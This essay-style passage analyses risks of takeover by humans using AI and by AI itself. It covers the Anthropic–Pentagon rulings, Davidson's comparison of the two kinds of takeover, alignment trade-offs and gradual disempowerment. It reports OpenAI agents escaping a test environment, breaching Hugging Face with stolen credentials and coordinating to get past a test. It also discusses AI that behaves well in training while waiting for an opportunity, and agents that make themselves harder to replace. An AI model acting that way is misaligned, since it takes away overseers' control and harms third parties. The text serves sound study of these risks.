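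On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose such sweeping penalties. She also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before the government declared it a danger.

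A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September in the case about the other law, upholding the designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks. The judges worried that a model with too many restrictions could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

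Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The courts also described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin wrote that the two limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The appeals court stressed restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Both descriptions may be partly right, because a model's training can make it refuse some requests even if its maker can't see or control how a customer uses it. In one 2025 incident, Claude refused a health agency's requests because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version.

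Forethought had expected contract terms to be a fairly durable safeguard, because a government can't change them on its own. But in this dispute, the Pentagon could instead cancel the contracts, turn to other suppliers and make an example of the company that had refused. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so other companies have a strong reason to agree to whatever the Pentagon asks. The outcome also shows that even a very valuable AI company is far from ruling a country.

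The law remains unsettled. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree. Lin's ruling was still in effect when the appeals court decided the other case, but Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

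Congress could settle part of the argument by banning the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans. "All lawful uses" would then exclude such surveillance, whichever company supplied the model, and elected legislators would have set the limit. But somebody would still have to notice if the government broke the law. Anthropic can't directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude, and an agency that had replaced its analysts with AI would have fewer people who could report a violation.

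## How the danger compares with that of AI acting on its own

When an agency replaces its analysts with AI, it loses people who could report a crime or stop the AI from disobeying. Human takeover and AI takeover can therefore arise from the same situation, in which very capable AI does most of an organisation's work and few people check it.

A human takeover using AI differs from an AI takeover in whose goals the AI serves. Suppose an army controls its drones through one AI system. In a human takeover, a general tells the system to surround the parliament, and it does. In an AI takeover, the system stops following the general's orders and uses the drones for a purpose nobody gave it.

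AI takeover requires a failure of alignment, in which developers train a system that pursues goals they didn't intend and their tests don't reveal the problem. People could use AI to take over without such a failure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that harmful human use can begin with a system that works exactly as intended. In that case, the failure is in the checks on the operator, such as courts, colleagues or rival companies.

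A takeover by a person using AI, or by AI acting on its own, could happen within days or over many years. A person might be able to start sooner, with weaker AI, because a president already commands an army and the head of an AI company already has money and data centres. An AI system acting on its own would first have to gain such resources while its makers were trying to control it. Once it had them, it could move faster than a person who has to stop and read reports.

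In an AI takeover, the president and the AI company's chief executive would lose power along with everyone else, so both should want to hear about warning signs. In a human takeover, one of them may be the culprit and could dismiss auditors who noticed signs of the plot. But a human plotter may need accomplices who could reveal the plan, while thousands of copies of an AI system might cooperate without any of them alerting a person.

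A takeover by people using AI seems easier to reverse than a takeover by AI itself, because rulers die and their successors may want something else. This would be less true if AI helped a ruler live much longer or kept enforcing the ruler's wishes after death. An AI system that had taken over could keep copying itself onto new machines indefinitely, and recovery would be impossible if it killed everyone.

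### Would a human ruler be worse?

Vinge suggested in 1993 that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an amplified human. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, makes a more detailed case in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note. He compares how bad each kind of takeover would be, leaving aside how likely each is.

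Davidson first compares a typical person with a typical AI system. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel, and people can still gain from behaving badly when nobody is watching. Developers can reward an AI system for kindness and honesty during training, and can monitor it much more closely than a society can monitor its members. He therefore expects future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

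But a typical person doesn't seize a country, so Davidson then compares only the people and AI systems that would seize power. We know roughly how much human values vary, but the values of future AI are very uncertain, so the worst AI systems could be much worse than the worst people.

A made-up scale shows how this could reverse the result. Suppose higher scores mean better values, and the average human scores 0 while the average AI system scores 1. Any human or AI system that scores below −2 seizes power. The table assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and measures their spread by the standard deviation.

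| | Average score | Spread | Average among those who seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | −2.4 |
| AI systems | 1 | 3 | −3.6 |
| Humans, if their values vary more | 0 | 3 | −3.8 |

In the first two rows, AI systems are better than humans on average, but the AI systems that seize power are worse than the humans who do. But Davidson thinks human values may also vary a great deal. The people most willing to seize power are likely to be unusually narcissistic, callous and manipulative, and some might be sadistic or want revenge, which he considers less likely in AI. In the last row, where human values vary as much as AI values, the humans who seize power are slightly worse than the AI systems that do.

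He also doubts that bad values are the main reason an AI system would take over. Its developers might give it good goals but fail to make it accept correction, and it might then take over to pursue those goals. If seizing power had nothing to do with values, the AI systems that seized it would still average 1 in this example.

A human ruler might also make disastrous mistakes that a more competent AI system would avoid, although the ruler could take advice from AI. In the ruler's favour, people often behave badly because it helps them get ahead, and someone who already controls everything has less to gain from doing so.

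Davidson's most serious doubt about his argument is that training may make future AI models less kind than today's. Current models seem kind partly because developers reward them for being helpful and honest. Future models may spend most of their training on tasks such as programming, where software scores the results automatically. This could give them a strong drive to make progress or finish on time, and an AI ruler with such drives might use most of the world's resources for things of no value to people. Davidson still leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

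### The case for preferring a human ruler

Many replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong disagreed with Davidson. One commenter recalled that people there had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. The commenter thought Davidson's own arguments pointed to the same conclusion. On this view, human values vary less than those of AIs, and most people at least want recognisable things such as friendship and pleasure.

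Several replies disputed how much we can learn from the good behaviour of today's AI. They argued that a clever enough AI system would behave well during training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns rewards. Training would then not distinguish a system with good goals from one waiting for an opportunity. Another commenter asked what it could mean to say that an AI system is only playing a kind character if it plays that character in every relevant situation. But no developer can observe how a system behaves once it has really taken over the world.

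Davidson expects AI to care about things that people can at least understand. One critic responded that AI systems often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers wanted, such as identifying rulers instead of tumours. Presumably many of the tumours in the training pictures had a ruler beside them. This is good evidence that training can instil the wrong goal, but identifying rulers is still a goal that people can understand. The critic expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to recognise, but acknowledged having no strong evidence for this.

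The same critic argued that AI takeover is much more likely than human takeover to end in human extinction, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead. Another commenter replied that no human has ever been free to act on that wish, because past conquerors needed followers. A dictator with advanced AI, the commenter argued, could replace all of them and might kill nearly everyone. The critic answered that even tyrants usually want something from other people, if only their fear, and that survivors of a terrible regime might recover.

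How bad an AI takeover would be also depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is fairly easy, an AI that took over might have nearly the values its developers intended, but if it is hard, the AI's goals could be almost anything. One commenter thought Davidson was right about the easy case but expected newer training methods, which reward a system for getting results, to make alignment harder.

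Someone whose main fear is extinction would probably prefer human rule, since a human ruler is more likely than an AI to keep some people alive. Someone who most fears deliberate cruelty has more reason to agree with Davidson. The disagreement is partly about which of these outcomes is worse, so more knowledge about AI would not fully settle it.

### Alignment with the operator, the law or the public

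Making AI more obedient to its operator reduces the danger of AI takeover but can increase the danger of human takeover. Suppose a company builds an AI system that could take over a country. If training succeeds, the system obeys its operator, who has a 5 per cent chance of using it to seize power. If training fails, the system has a 20 per cent chance of seizing power for itself.

| Chance that training succeeds | AI takeover | Human takeover | Either |
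|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 2% | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| 90%, and the system refuses illegal orders | 2% | 0.9% | 2.9% |

In this example, better training nearly halves the total chance of a takeover but nearly doubles the chance of a human takeover. It lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 8 percentage points and raises the chance of a human takeover by 2, so it does more harm than good only if a human takeover is more than four times as bad as an AI takeover. Someone who agrees with Davidson that a human takeover would be worse can therefore still consider AI takeover the more urgent problem if they think it is much more likely.

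The true numbers could be very different. An obedient system is also more useful, so armies and ministries might give it more to do, which would give an operator more opportunities to misuse it.

In the last row, the system refuses illegal orders, which is assumed to lower the operator's chance of seizing power from 5 to 1 per cent. The law would then protect people from the operator as well as from the AI. But a leader with a loyal parliament can change the law before giving the order, and some countries' laws already give the ruler almost unlimited power.

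Developers could instead train AI to serve the public, even when that means refusing an operator's legal orders. The system would then have to judge what is good for the public, and people might be unable to correct it if it judged badly. One commenter on LessWrong argued that an AI system that simply disliked suffering and valued consciousness and truth should favour AI takeover if takeover were easy. The commenter preferred training AI for little more than obedience and peacefulness, but that would do much less to stop an operator who wanted to take over.

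A system could serve the public in a more limited way by refusing to help with a seizure of power, without trying to stop it by force or resisting when people shut it down. The operator would then lose the system's help without the system taking power itself. This works only if the operator can't retrain the system or switch to one that obeys.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on which dangers from AI they consider most serious. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read each other's, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

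Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or permanent authoritarian rule. They rated each risk twice, first assuming that the world carries on as usual, and then assuming that governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average chance of a catastrophe for five of the 24 risks.

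| Risk | As usual | With cost-effective efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts evidently considered power centralisation and AI misalignment about equally dangerous. The one-point difference is much smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95 per cent interval for power centralisation runs from 12 to 25 per cent. When everyone chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent.

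Power centralisation and AI misalignment are much broader categories than human takeover and AI takeover, so these figures don't estimate either kind of takeover. Power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so a company that made its owners extremely rich could count even if it never ruled anyone. AI misalignment includes any AI that acts against ethical standards or its users' goals. The highest-ranked risk, dangerous capabilities, covers harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and ordinary failures.

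A coup is also hard to place on the scale of harm. An authoritarian takeover counts as "severe", one level below catastrophic. Permanent authoritarian rule is in the top level, along with a financial loss of $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes may not be equally bad.

The experts may also have been too pessimistic. People who worry about AI are more likely to join such a survey, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Of the 272 surveyed, 80 claimed expertise in power centralisation and 125 in misalignment. The experts disagreed more about these two risks than about familiar ones such as cybercrime, because there is no historical record of how often power centralisation or misalignment leads to catastrophe.

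### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

Eight months after the survey ended, an incident at OpenAI showed how the same AI systems can pose both dangers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), the models got onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. They were apparently looking for information to help them complete their task.

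METR found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board to work out how to get past a common hacking test.

OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it attributes the incident to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This resembles Davidson's worry about AI that is too determined to finish its work. The agents took a serious step that nobody had asked for, but they seem to have done so to get a good result on the test, and there is no sign that they were trying to gain lasting power.

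People's decisions made the attack possible, too. Staff had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had seen models escaping from their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Some sceptics therefore found the result unsurprising. They also suspected that OpenAI gained from making its technology seem powerful.

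A model available only inside OpenAI was mainly responsible for the attack, and Constantin reports that European rules may not cover it. The model could have been just as useful to an executive who wanted to attack a competitor, and few outsiders would have known what it could do. An attack ordered by an executive might have been harder to discover, because the people in charge would have had no reason to investigate it.

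Incidents can go undiscovered for a long time even when the company has no reason to hide them. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

Better records of what agents do would help against both dangers, as long as someone who doesn't answer to the company's leaders can read them too. If only the leaders have access, they can catch agents that disobey them, but no one else can use the records to catch the leaders misusing obedient agents.

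### When it is unclear who is in charge

Suppose the owner of an investment fund tells AI agents to make it grow and approves 300 of their proposals a day without reading them. If the agents faithfully pursue growth, the owner becomes richer and more powerful, which is a case of human power concentration. If the agents begin to propose changes that make themselves harder to replace, the owner will approve those too, with the same signature as before.

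One test is whether the owner could still take back control. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone doesn't permanently disempower people while they can still make effective decisions, replace the AI and revise the arrangement. An owner keeps a lot of control if they could dismiss the agents tomorrow and hire people instead, but much less if nobody else understands the fund's investments any more, whatever the terms of the contract.

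A president might have only AI advisers. Even if she read every report and made every decision, they could influence her by presenting three options and leaving out a fourth. If the company that trained them had arranged this, its chief executive would hold some of the president's power. If nobody had intended it, the AI systems would be steering the government. The president could have the same experience in both cases, and believe she was in charge.

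She would have a better chance of noticing if she also listened to human experts, a free press and political opponents. A dictator who has silenced them has no independent way to check what the AI advisers report. A successful human takeover could therefore make a later AI takeover easier.

Managers can also make an AI system's misbehaviour their own by knowingly exploiting it. Suppose a firm tells its AI agents to win more customers, and they steal a competitor's data to do it. If the managers report the theft and stop the agents, this is a failure of control. But if they secretly keep using the data after finding out, they have chosen to keep an illegal advantage for the firm.

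A commenter on LessWrong similarly wrote that takeovers by people using AI and takeovers by AI itself are "not absolutely distinct", because any person who took over the world would observe, decide and act largely through AI, while any AI system that did so would be a product of human training and would start out inside a human organisation.

### When operators lose influence too

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how competition could lead people to hand over one decision after another until AI runs most of the economy, culture and government.

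They argue that these systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on human work. Most of a café's customers can pay for coffee because someone else needs their labour. If AI did that work better and more cheaply, many customers would lose their income, and businesses would have less reason to provide what they want.

Competition makes it hard to resist letting AI agents act unchecked. Suppose half of an industry's output comes from companies whose managers check their agents' decisions, and half from companies that skip the checks. If skipping them is profitable despite the extra mistakes, the first group might grow by 5 per cent a year and the second by 15 per cent. Even if no manager ever changed their mind about checking, the companies that don't check would produce about 86 per cent of the output after 20 years and about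 99 per cent after 50.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this. Even if every company's agents did exactly what the company wanted, competition would still reward companies for leaving more decisions to the agents. Governments could try to limit this, but companies that profited from it could use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

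At first, people might not mind making fewer and fewer decisions, because those who owned shares or received a basic income could become richer. In a worse scenario, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities even as the economy boomed.

Kulveit and colleagues think much power could pass to AI systems at the expense of humans in general, whereas debate about AI often focuses on power passing to a few people. They expect AI to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee it closely. An operator could then own a vast business but have little influence over what it did.

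There is some evidence for the first steps. At the software company that doubled its output, people reviewed a smaller share of the code changes than before. But managers could bring back human review if they were willing to work more slowly. Nobody has shown that such changes would lead to a permanent loss of control. Owners could still order their AI systems to stop, as long as the systems obeyed and courts enforced property rights.

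Whether a few people could stay in charge probably depends on whether they have rivals. If three rulers each had an army run by AI, one who insisted on approving every move might lose a war to one who didn't. Concentration of power among humans could then lead to control by AI. A single world ruler would be under much less pressure to delegate and could make decisions slowly.

Even that ruler might not stay in control for long. Ambitious subordinates could compete for the ruler's favour by letting AI do more of their work, and the ruler would depend on AI to find out what they were doing. To check whether the AI's reports were true, the ruler would need people who understood the work and dared to report bad news.
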